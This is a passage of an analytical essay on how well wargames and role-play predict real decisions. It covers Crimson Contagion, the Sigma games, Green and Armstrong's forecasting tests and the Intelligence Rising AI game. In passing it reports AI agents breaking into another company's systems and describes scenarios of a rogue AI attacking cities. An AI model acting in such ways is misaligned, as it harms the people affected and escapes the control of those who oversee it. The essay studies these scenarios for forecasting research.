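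People often quote the Crimson Contagion scenario's forecast of 586,000 American deaths, a total that COVID-19 passed in the spring of 2021 on its way to more than a million. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) gives the number as part of the background that the organisers supplied. No player's decision affected it, and the scenario described an influenza for which the country had a partly useful stockpiled vaccine and effective drugs, so the match with COVID-19 is a coincidence.

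The findings from the play itself were much better. HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and not enough money to pay them. Officials did not understand how they could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in an emergency. The country could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and foreign suppliers would also be short. States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion. Like the emergency agency in Rubel's example, these players learned facts about their own institutions that would have been true whatever the virus.

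Even this exercise contained a clear error. HHS wrote that the federal disaster relief fund was "likely not available" because the Stafford Act, which governs the fund, does not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Act, and within a month he had approved major disaster declarations for every state. The players had read the law and noted the lack of precedent, but a president under pressure set one. Games about AI are likely to produce similar errors when players argue about which legal powers a government could use against a company or a data centre.

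The exercise also left out the period that mattered most, because play began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when the health secretary had already declared an emergency. The equivalent date for COVID-19, counting from the first confirmed case in the United States, was about 7 March 2020. The majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that the initial federal response did not reflect how severe the crisis was. Crimson Contagion could not have exposed that failure, since its players started after somebody else had recognised the danger.

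According to HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, the administration did little about many of the lessons. It had little time, since the official who directed the exercise signed his covering message on 9 December 2019 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December.

### The games that nobody counts

These cases are famous because later events resembled them. CENTCOM declassified the Desert Crossing report in 2004, when the occupation of Iraq was already in trouble, and the archive published it in 2006. HHS released the Crimson Contagion report in September 2020, after a member of the public requested it during the pandemic. Few people would have requested the records of a game in which Iraq settled down peacefully, or of one about a pandemic that never happened.

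There must be many such games. The Joint War Games Agency usually ran exercises for senior officials three or four times a year, according to the catalogue entry for its *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. That makes 18 to 24 over the six years of the Sigma series, and the agency also ran games for lower ranks. Historians write about the Vietnam games, but nobody seems to have counted how many of the others described a crisis that never happened or that went quite differently. Losing sides run games too. Japanese officers played through the attack on Midway weeks before they lost four carriers there.

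The number of games matters because some may match later events by luck. Suppose 100 organisations each run a game about the future, and each game independently has a 5% chance of looking prophetic by luck. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so there is a 99.4% chance that at least one does, even if the games have no predictive power. At least one would also be very likely to look prophetic if the games predicted well, so finding one is very weak evidence that they do.

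The same selection happens within a single game. A Sigma report contains a scenario, messages between the teams and a discussion afterwards, all full of statements about what might come next. Admirers quote the two dates that came close. Judging how impressive they are would require listing every dated statement in all ten games and checking what share came true.

Vague findings are also easier to match to later events. The warning of "rival forces bidding for power" was sensible, but it was likely to come true because it would fit many countries whose ruler foreigners had removed by force. The Stafford Act finding was specific enough to be wrong, so a correct finding of that kind would be stronger evidence.

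At the Hoover event, Jacquelyn Schneider cautioned against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. But the publicity for her own event described the Sigma games as a "chillingly accurate forecast", and an audience will probably remember that phrase longer than her caution.

### Checking Intelligence Rising against 2026

Intelligence Rising allows a slightly fairer test. Its facilitators listed what usually happens in the game, based on 43 games that ended in July 2024, so later events count as new evidence. But the list relies mainly on three facilitators' memories, aided by record forms for only 17 of the games, and it uses vague words like "often" and gives no dates.

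The game did well on the speed of AI progress, but the players had nothing to do with it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they deliberately made the technology tree run faster than they expected real research to go. They wanted players to feel that progress might be quick, and a short timeline also kept the world politically familiar until the end. To their chagrin, the exaggerated pace turned out to be more accurate than their real estimates. This shows that the designers' forecasts were too slow. The pace was built into the game, just as the death toll in Crimson Contagion came from its scenario. The end of the tree can't be checked yet, because at two years a turn, a game that started in 2020 would finish between 2028 and 2032.

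The game's designers misjudged which companies would matter. All the companies in the game are giants, and start-ups appear only as occasional outside shocks. By 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues had conceded that start-ups led the development of the most innovative AI, and two companies that began as start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, have been at the centre of events in 2026. The designers had tried adding other teams in early, unstructured versions of the game, but found that teams without advanced research of their own had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. They then gave Microsoft a team, partly because it had invested in OpenAI. More runs could not have corrected the mistake, because players could not form a company that the game did not include.

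The patterns in the players' behaviour are harder to score. One is that governments react slowly, usually after a technology has already caused trouble. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Eleven weeks is quick for a government, but the accord still followed the trouble, and it is voluntary. This is a hit, but an easy one, because governments also regulated cars and social media late, as the facilitators point out, and anybody could have made the same prediction without playing.

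Another pattern allows a sharper test. In the games, an election that moves the American presidency from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupts earlier AI policy and damages trust with other countries. Donald Trump won the election four months after the facilitators' records stop, and on his first day in office he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which fits the pattern. But in September 2026 he agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The pattern has so far been wrong about trust with other countries, at least with China.

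The incident channel also resembles the back channel to Beijing that RAND's players wanted, although the two governments announced theirs openly. The idea that such a channel would appeal to both sides counts as a hit. We cannot tell whether a cabinet would use it while an AI was attacking American cities, which was the question RAND's players faced.

The facilitators also report that cooperation usually starts when a state nationalises a company or takes it into a partnership. In September 2026, the companies moved first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. The White House accord came more than two weeks later, and no state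 has nationalised an AI company. It is too early to tell whether these events fit the pattern. They will not if the companies keep their promises without a law requiring it, but they will if the promises lapse until a government steps in.

In the games, companies talk about safety to governments but neglect it in private and spend on it only at the end. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety worries, even though the facilitator nearly always offered the choice. Real companies did hold back in 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI had suspended some of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026), and Reuters relayed a WSJ report that OpenAI had later shelved a model that did badly in safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Anthropic said it had paused its riskier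 training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

The claim about the final step can't yet be judged right or wrong, because the "most advanced AI" in the game is a transformative system that no company has built. Games in which players paused earlier are a closer comparison. The facilitators say such pauses often prevented catastrophe, but describe them as "perhaps less realistic". They were wrong about that, since pauses have happened. Public announcements can't show what companies neglect in private, and the games would lead us to distrust those announcements.

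The darkest pattern is that the side losing the race often attacks the winner just before the winner deploys its system. Nothing like this has happened, but that is not yet evidence either way, because the claim covers only the last stage of a race. The facilitators could make their other patterns easier to test by adding a deadline and a condition. For example, they report that in the few games where states agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, at least one powerful party usually broke the agreement in secret. They could restate this as a forecast that if the United States and China sign such a treaty, investigators will catch a major party cheating within two years.

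## How well does role-playing predict decisions in real conflicts?

To measure how often role-playing predicts real decisions, researchers have to disguise settled conflicts, have people act them out, and count how often the actors reach the decision that the real parties reached. Successes picked out afterward cannot give this rate. In *Role Playing* (2001), forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong reviewed five such cases. Role-players reached the real decision 56% of the time, while people who gave their opinion without role-playing picked it 16% of the time.

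Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) reused four of Armstrong's conflicts, added two, and compared the role-players' forecasts with those of professional game theorists. Green and Armstrong came to call the role-playing method simulated interaction. People act out the parties to a conflict, and the researchers use their decision as the forecast.

### How a test worked

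For each conflict, the researchers wrote a description of no more than two pages, a short note on each role, and a list of three to six possible decisions. They disguised names and other details so that people would not remember the ending. Nearly all the players were university students. Green told them to read and adopt their role before reading about the conflict. The players put on badges with their characters' names, formed groups with one player per role, and negotiated in spare rooms and lobbies, usually for between half an hour and an hour. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the description. At the end they marked the decision on the list that matched theirs, and each group counted as one forecast. Players who ran out of time marked the decision they thought their group would have reached.

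Other students got the same kind of description and list and picked the decision they thought most likely, without role-playing. The game theorists received the material by email. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, so game theorists should have had an advantage.

One of the conflicts added later, in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), was a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow to Iraq, a dry country with almost no other water. Both states were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and their troops were massing on the border. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called the two sides together. The role-play could end with Syria releasing more water,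 Iraq bombing the dam, or Iraq declaring war. Syria released more water, and nine of the ten groups that role-played the dispute reached the same decision.

The artists' protest was much harder to predict. Armstrong had found it in a 1982 newspaper report from the Netherlands, where members of an artists' union occupied a major gallery and demanded generous support from the government. The government conceded, which was one of six possible endings on the list. Only 5% of the students who judged from the description and 6% of the game theorists picked that ending. Of the 14 groups that acted out the protest, four reached it, and nine of the other ten reached something similar.

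### The results

In Green's 2002 study of six conflicts, role-players reached the real decision 64% of the time, while game theorists picked it 37% of the time and students using their own judgement 28%. People more often quote the figures from Armstrong's commentary on the study. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) leaves out one conflict, between a drug company and its customers, in which players acted only the company's board and nobody played the customers. On the other five, role-players were right 61% of the time, game theorists 28% and unaided students 27%, while blind guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

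The dropped conflict was the only one that the game theorists had predicted better than the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Dropping the one case where a method did worse, after seeing the results, is usually a bad sign. But Armstrong had a decent reason, because he had already written that role-playing is most appropriate when the parties interact. The change also lowered the role-players' score by three points, though it widened their lead over the game theorists from 27 points to 33.

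In 2005 Green added three conflicts to those five. The table shows his combined results as percentages of correct forecasts, with the number of groups in brackets in the last column.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 (14) |
| Strike threat by American football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 (10) |
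| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 (12) |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 (10) |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 (17) |
| Employee's grievance over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 (105) |

These results surprise most people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict specialists how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students acting out the roles. Armstrong wrote in Knowledge at Wharton that he had worked on forecasting since 1960 and had never seen a method improve so much on the others.

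### What 60% means when guessing scores 28%

Someone who guesses at random from these lists is right 28% of the time. Role-playing is right 60% of the time, which is 32 of the 72 points between guessing and perfect accuracy, or 44% of the way. A forecaster who knew the answer 44% of the time and guessed the rest would get the same score (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.28 ≈ 0.60). Game theorists and unaided students scored 31%, about 4% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

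Accuracy also varied widely around the average. Role-playing closed 85% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy in the Iraq and Syria case, but only 14% in the artists' protest. A sponsor does not know in advance how well role-playing will predict a particular conflict.

Running the same role-play several times helps. When Green took the most common decision among the groups as the forecast for each conflict, he was right on seven of the eight. The game theorists' most common choice was right on three. Less common decisions can be useful too. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the talks would end with the contract cancelled, but 42% of role-plays ended that way, as did the real talks. The most common outcome of the role-plays was wrong, but anyone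 who had looked at all of them would have had reason to prepare for a cancellation.

### Acting, thinking and expertise

Seeing a conflict from each party's point of view does not seem enough to explain the players' accuracy. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to think through what each party would do in nine conflicts, without acting them out. They collected 101 forecasts from 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from second-year undergraduates. The experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, where chance was 28%. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

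So imagining yourself in someone else's position does little good if you do it alone. The benefit seems to come from the interaction, when a real person rejects your offer or makes a threat you had not expected. Schelling's definition of a game, with separate groups that cannot see each other's plans, includes this interaction. On this evidence, organisers of discussion exercises who ask a table of experts what Beijing would do would learn more by having some of those experts play Beijing from another room.

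Expertise made little difference in any of the tests. In 2005, game theorists with fewer than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time. Spending longer on the task did not help. Green also tried casting the steel company's role-play more carefully, asking for "natural leaders" to play the chairman and people who were good with numbers to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of those eight groups were right, compared with five of the nine cast at random. For the nurses' dispute, he recruited two groups of people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement after 90 minutes, though both picked the real decision when he asked how the talks would have ended. Two groups are too few to show whether practitioners are better than students. Armstrong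 advised in 2001 that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent.

Experts did better when they had to use what they knew in a structured way. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked them to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the possible decisions. The researchers then used the decision matched to the most similar conflict as the forecast. On the same eight conflicts, these forecasts were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts using unaided judgement. For experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60%, about as good as role-playing and without needing students to play the parts. But the method needs precedents, and nobody has direct experience of a crisis over superhuman AI.

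### How much weight can eight conflicts bear?

Like RAND's four runs, the 105 role-plays are not independent, because groups that act out the same dispute share a description, so the sample that matters is the eight conflicts. Role-playing beat the game theorists on all eight, which would happen about once in 256 attempts (0.5⁸) if the methods were equally good, so role-playing was very likely better on conflicts like these. Its success rate is much less certain. If the eight were a random sample of conflicts, a rough 95% interval for the average would run from 45% to 79%.

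The researchers chose the conflicts rather than sampling them at random, and conflicts that interest forecasting researchers may be unusually hard to predict by judgement, which would exaggerate the advantage of role-playing. Armstrong checked for this by comparing the conflicts that unaided judges found easy with those they found hard, and role-playing roughly halved the errors in both groups. In separate commentaries, Ido Erev and colleagues and Paul Goodwin suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. In response, Green chose the three conflicts for his 2005 study to match types that researchers had already tried to forecast with game theory, such as a struggle over a shared resource. The game theorists' accuracy did improve, to 39% on those three, but the role-players' was 63%.

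The game theorists may not have used game theory. Green first wrote to 558 of them, and only 21 sent back a forecast. Six of those who declined said it was not appropriate to apply game theory to such problems, and one explained that the outcome depended on the psychology of the players, which mathematics does not cover. Green found no evidence that the participants had built formal models, so we can't learn much about game theory from these tests. But they show that people who think about conflict for a living, given a short description and half an hour or so, did no better than students, which is the more useful comparison for a government choosing between a panel of experts and a game.

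The multiple-choice format made the task easier, because the real decision was always on the list and the players saw the list before they started. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the options after they knew the outcome. In the other two, the football strike and the nurses' dispute, role-players scored 60% and 82%, so there is no sign that hindsight inflated the results. Both methods also used the same lists, which keeps the comparison between them fair. But 62% is a score for choosing from a short list that always included the right answer, and people in a real crisis don't have such a list.

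A harder problem is that all of these results come from two men who expected role-playing to win. Armstrong supplied four of the six conflicts in the 2002 study. He also discloses in his commentary that, with the editor's permission, he had told Green the journwould accept the paper if he responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong thought it unlikely that participants were trying to give the researchers the results they hoped for, because people care more about looking good than about helping an experimenter. This is not very reassuring, because the researchers also wrote the materials and ran many of the sessions. Armstrong asked for a believer in game theory to repeat the study and invited game theorists to supply their own conflicts, but by 2002 none had. In 2005 Green still knew of no comparable tests apart from his own and Armstrong's, and the two also produced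 the role-thinking study.

*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post, describes another objection, from the commentator Bolton, who argued that people need game theory to design a role-play. He has a point, because somebody has to decide who the parties are, what each one knows and what they can do, and those choices are already an analysis of the conflict. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that none of the commentators' concerns threatened his conclusion that forecasters should prefer role-playing. That seems right for ordinary disputes, because a competent reporter can describe a pay dispute without any theory, but Bolton's objection is stronger for conflicts where there are no events to report yet.

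### What a game about an AI crisis lacks

Green's writers described real conflicts. In one, Syria and Iraq both wanted the water and the reservoir was filling, so the writers only had to leave out the outcome. Designers of a game about an AI crisis have to invent the situation itself, and their games lack most of what made Green's tests work.

It is uncertain who the parties to a conflict over AI would be, as the absence of start-ups from Intelligence Rising showed. Their motives are also less familiar. A student can play a nurse who wants more pay, or a general who fears that his country will run out of water, because she has wanted and feared things herself. Nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want, so the AI Futures Project rolls dice to decide.

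The AI Futures exercise has no fixed list of options from which to calculate a chance rate, so nobody could tell whether a score of 60% was impressive. Green's players also made only one decision, while the AI Futures exercise runs through many, each of which changes the next. Even if players got each one right 60% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would get three in a row right only 22% of the time (0.6³).

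Worst of all, no real outcome exists yet to score predictions against, so a designer cannot tell if players consistently misjudge how a president would react to a rogue AI.

Like RAND's exercise, one of the conflicts that Green tested took place within a single committee. Ten steel company managers with competing interests had to decide whether to buy expensive new plants. Seventeen groups acted it out, and ten of them made the same choice as the real managers. So a game played entirely within one government can be of some use in predicting what that government's committee would recommend, provided that the players have competing interests and that their briefing resembles the one a real committee would get.

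Green's numbers also give a rough upper limit on how far one game should move the analyst who thinks there is a 20% chance that an American cabinet would ask China for help with a rogue AI. Suppose there were four possible decisions, and players picked the real one 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three, so that each wrong decision came up 13% of the time. If the analyst watched one game in which the players asked for China's help, Bayes' rule would take her from 20% to 53% (0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.107)). This assumes that an AI crisis is as easy to act out as a pay dispute. With unfamiliar parties and an invented briefing it will be harder, so the earlier estimate of 25% for RAND's game is probably more accurate.

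Some disputes over AI meet Green's conditions. When a regulator and an AI company are arguing over a licence, everybody knows who the parties are and roughly what they want, there are only a few possible outcomes, and a decision will come within months. A researcher could run ten role-plays now, publish the results, and later compare them with the decision. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts, which would also remove any suspicion that hindsight had influenced the results. A few dozen such tests would show how well role-playing predicts ordinary decisions about AI. If it failed on those, there would be little reason to trust its predictions about a crisis.

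## Does it matter who the players are?

Nearly all of Green's players were students, and he found little sign that expertise would have helped them. But his students had no theory about how nurses or steel companies behave, whereas people who play AI games tend to arrive with views about AI, often the same ones as everyone else at the table.

### Who has played the AI games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the groups that played their 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each instead of the usual eight to 12. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and AI risk is one of its main causes. Existing groups requested the other 38 games. These included seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. The list has no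 category for government departments, so any ministry that booked a game is presumably among the three groups marked "other".

Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Eight games were entirely online. Of the rest, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore. The players tended to be young, well educated and fairly affluent. In at least ten games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and in 14 more at least a couple of players were doing one or the other. At most four games had no players working in the field or training for it.

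*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026 with a different mixture of players. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers played members of the Principals Committee, the same roles as in the rogue AI exercise. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI's safety and the jobs it has taken, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Law students have to guess what a briefing for the real committee looks like, while some former officials may have written one.

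### Unlike officials, and like each other

The choice of players matters because they may not decide as the people they portray would, and because they may share beliefs with each other and with the designers. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Former National Security Council staff would be good stand-ins for current staff, but they have had similar careers and probably share many assumptions about China. Randomly chosen voters would disagree more, but few would know what the council does.

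Running a game more times does not correct for beliefs the players share. If players from AI governance had a company skip its safety tests in 80% of games, while real executives in that position would skip them 50% of the time, more games with the same sort of players would only estimate the 80% more precisely.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that their players' knowledge of AI makes the games more realistic. This is probably true for technical moves, because someone who trains models for a living knows roughly what a laboratory can do in two years. But this expertise gives them no special insight into how a president would respond to such a move.

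Players' backgrounds affect how they play. People from technical jobs concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on regulation and markets. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suggest either that the players were expressing their own convictions or that the team was cynically trying to gain soft power. If the first explanation is right, the games are weak evidence about whether a real company or government would do the same.

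The finding that no team held back its most advanced AI seems to avoid this problem, because many of the players came from backgrounds where people worry about safety. A result that goes against the players' beliefs should be stronger evidence than one that agrees with them, so perhaps the pressure of a race is strong enough to overcome good intentions.

But people in AI governance have also read a great deal about how races push companies to cut corners. A player who believes this theory will act it out when she plays Alphabet, because she is trying to portray the company realistically, so her choices would not be independent evidence for it. Players who had never encountered the theory would provide a better test, but at most four of the 43 games could have consisted of such people, which is too few to compare with the rest.

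### Do leaders decide differently from ordinary people?

Nobody has run the same AI game with both serving cabinet members and its usual players. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on both political elites and ordinary people.

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, collected the results of 26 such studies. The elites were people such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In each experiment, the researchers randomly varied something that participants read or saw (the treatment) and measured how much it changed their decisions or opinions (the treatment effect). Kertzer compared the effects on elites and the public 162 times and found a statistically significant difference in 39 cases, or 24%. Even if the two groups never differed, 162 tests would produce about eight false positives (0.05 × 162).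 He therefore applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which left 19 differences, or 12%.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, checked Kertzer's analysis and found that its main result held up: elites and the public generally respond similarly to experimental treatments. They first dropped 23 comparisons that did not involve a real political treatment and combined similar ones from the same study. Then they looked separately at the treatments that had a detectable effect on at least one group. The result does not necessarily mean that students can stand in for senators.

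| Comparisons included | Number | Elites and public differ | Still differ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 39 (24%) | 19 (12%) |
| Unsuitable ones dropped, similar ones combined | 90 | 32 (36%) | 21 (23%) |
| Only treatments that moved the public | 28 | 13 (46%) | 12 (43%) |
| Only treatments that moved the elites | 30 | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |

Most treatments had no detectable effect on either elites or the public. If a paragraph about tariffs affects neither senators nor shopkeepers, their reactions match, but we can't tell from this whether they think alike. They may not have read it carefully. When a treatment did affect elites, it usually affected the public by a different amount.

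The 63% probably exaggerates the gap, though. Many of the elite samples were small, so chance could easily make an effect look bigger than it was. Selecting the treatments with a clear effect on elites favours these inflated effects, which are more likely to differ from the public's.

The 12%, by contrast, may be too low. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that political science studies have, on average, only an 11% chance of detecting a real effect. At that rate, 162 tests would find about 18 differences even if elites and the public truly differed every time. Kertzer's studies must have had more statistical power than this, since they found 39 before the correction, and several of the most precise ones found almost no gap. But finding few differences is weak evidence that the rest don't exist. We can tell from these experiments that leaders react differently too often to ignore but not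 every time, though we can't tell how often.

Other researchers have tested whether politicians avoid common errors of judgement. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with people outside politics. One task, according to a 2018 correction to the paper, asked participants to vote on whether to extend a small loan programme. It tested for the sunk cost error, continuing with something because of what it has already cost. The politicians were more prone to this error than other people, and they stuck more firmly to whichever option the researchers presented as existing policy.

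Wording also swayed politicians' attitudes to risk. In a typical example of this framing effect, people choose differently when told how many lives a plan would save than when told how many people would die. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reports that researchers gave the same problem to Canadian members of parliament and to 515 Canadian citizens. Both groups showed a similar pattern, but the effect was larger among the MPs.

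If these results carry over to AI, players probably change course more easily than real leaders would. A president who has put his reputation and billions of dollars into a national AI project would find it harder to stop than a student who has put in two budget points. Games in which a government shuts down its own project may therefore give too much hope that a real government would.

Some research finds a wider gap. The book chapter *In a League of Their Own* sorts earlier studies by their results, and cites Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz's comparison of students with military officers as an example of work that found mostly differences. It counts Sheffer and colleagues among those that found mostly similarities, although their paper describes politicians as more biased. Both descriptions can be right, because the politicians made the same kinds of mistake as other people but some of their mistakes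 were bigger. This similarity is enough for a designer who only wants to know which way a threat will push a cabinet, but not for one who also wants to know how hard.

Differences among politicians may matter as much as the gap between politicians and everyone else. Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found the three groups about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. Willingness was greatest among committed ideologues, politicians in close contests and people who saw the other side as especially threatening. Averages across hundreds of officials can hide these differences. A single president decides whether to seize an AI company, so a game whose players match the average official could still be wrong about what that president would do.

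### Playing Beijing, and playing the other party

Half the teams in Intelligence Rising play Chinese roles, but very few of the players are Chinese. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were much more comfortable in Western roles than playing the Chinese government or a Chinese company. Over the years, players grew more confident in all the roles, but the facilitators doubt that confident portrayals are more accurate. Players who are unsure what the Chinese government would do may understand China better than those who are confident.

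An uncomfortable player can project, assuming the other side thinks as she does, or fall back on a stereotype. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem, how well foreign-policy elites understand the public. The elites underestimated how far signals from international organisations sway public opinion, and those who thought of the public as isolationist underestimated it most. The researchers found that the mistakes came mainly from stereotyping and much less from projection. The study didn't test players judging China's leaders, but those players have nothing comparable to the polls that the elites could consult about the public.

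The result also bears on RAND's games about the Chinese information campaign. One of RAND's main findings is that hostile messages succeed because the people they target already distrust the government and AI companies. That may be true, but all the players took the roles of cabinet-level officials, so the finding reflects what Washington insiders and law students think about angry Americans. RAND could test the idea by recruiting people who have lost their jobs and asking how they would react to the messages.

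Stereotypes may also explain some of the patterns in Intelligence Rising. The facilitators report that the players running China and the players running Tencent usually spent most of their turns at the same table, planning their moves together, although they had been introduced as separate teams and had not been told to cooperate. Western players evidently think of a Chinese technology company as an arm of the state. This is partly true, but the two can come into conflict. In 2020 Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and they stopped his company Ant Group's share sale days before it was due to take place. The state won, as the players would have expected, but a merged team could not have played out the dispute.

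Players also portrayed the Chinese government as steadier than the American one and at least as careful about AI safety. When China won the race, safety risks were often as low as the players could make them. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, say that over the years they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. That is a large change of mind to base partly on games in which mostly Western players acted as China, because such games can only show what people like the facilitators believe about Beijing. The new view may still be right, since the facilitators also read and talk to experts.

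Inviting Chinese players would help with obvious mistakes, though a Chinese graduate student in London could still misjudge how the Politburo would act. Running the same game in Beijing, with Chinese players in every role, including Washington's, would be more informative. Where the two groups portrayed the same side differently, at least one of them would have to be wrong about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to run such games in other parts of the world and compare the lessons.

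Players can struggle to portray a new American president as well as a foreign government. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll weighted by events in the game decides the American presidential election every second turn. If the other party wins, the same players have to play a president with different politics, often minutes after defending the old policy. The facilitators found that even American players were bad at this.

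That weakens their finding that a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president disrupts AI policy. The facilitators noticed that players portrayed the new Republican president in very different ways and took this as a sign of how uncertain a real transition would be, but it could also reflect poor acting. A player who disagrees with Republicans, or doesn't know any, may signal the change of party by withdrawing from treaties, and the disruption would then be an artifact of the game. Organisers could reduce the problem by bringing in a different player after the election, preferably someone who has worked for that party, since a new administration is also made up of different people.

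### When similar reactions are enough

Researchers who experiment on students have a good answer to much of this. They often want to know only how much a change in the situation alters people's decisions, and that doesn't require players who would make the same decisions as officials before the change.

Suppose that 30% of student groups in the blame experiment described earlier want to mobilise troops when the briefing blames an AI, and 50% when it blames China. Among real officials, the figures might be 10% and 30%. Blaming China adds 20 points in both groups, so an experiment on students would measure the effect of blame correctly but badly overestimate how often officials want to mobilise.

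This argument depends on students and officials reacting similarly, which the studies of elites support only in part. It can also fail when the two groups start from very different rates. Suppose 95% of student groups would telephone Beijing whoever they blamed. No change to the briefing could raise that figure by more than five points, so the researchers might conclude that blame hardly matters. The same change could have a large effect on officials if only 40% of them would telephone to begin with.

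Evidence that elites and the public hold similar opinions to begin with is harder to find. Kertzer also compared their answers to 1,504 foreign-policy questions from surveys of about 5,700 foreign-policy leaders and 20,500 members of the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, was as low as 0.38 in 2016. When he adjusted for demographic differences, it was between 0.76 and 0.90. Much of the disagreement therefore came from demographic differences between leaders and the public. This is mildly encouraging for the AI games, because their players are closer to officials in education than the public is, though not in age.

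Guntermann and Lenz instead compared elites and the public in the experiments' control groups, which received no treatment, and found a correlation of 0.87. But a high correlation doesn't mean that two groups give the same answers. If the public supported three policies at rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and officials supported them at 10%, 30% and 50%, the correlation would be 1, even though officials' support was 20 points lower for every policy.

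The choice of players affects how much a forecaster can learn from a game. When RAND's players asked China for help, the analyst's estimate of the chance that a real cabinet would do the same rose only from 20% to 25%, because she assumed that players would ask 60% of the time even if a real cabinet would not. If the organisers had recruited mostly people who already favoured cooperation with China on AI, that 60% might be 75%, and her estimate would rise only to 21%, however sincerely the players argued.

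RAND could measure some of this with little extra effort, because its games already mix former officials with law students. Before the discussion starts, each player could write down what the president should do. After a few dozen games, RAND would have enough answers to compare the two groups. It could also run the randomised test of blame on both groups. If blame shifted the students' answers about as much as the former officials', RAND could use students to study how blame affects decisions and keep the officials, who are harder to recruit, for games about what Washington would do.

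## Do players act as they would if the stakes were real?

Even if every player in an AI game had held the job they were playing, they would still know it was a game. A former national security adviser can recommend bombing a data centre in Shanghai knowing that nobody will die as a result.

### What players don't have to live with

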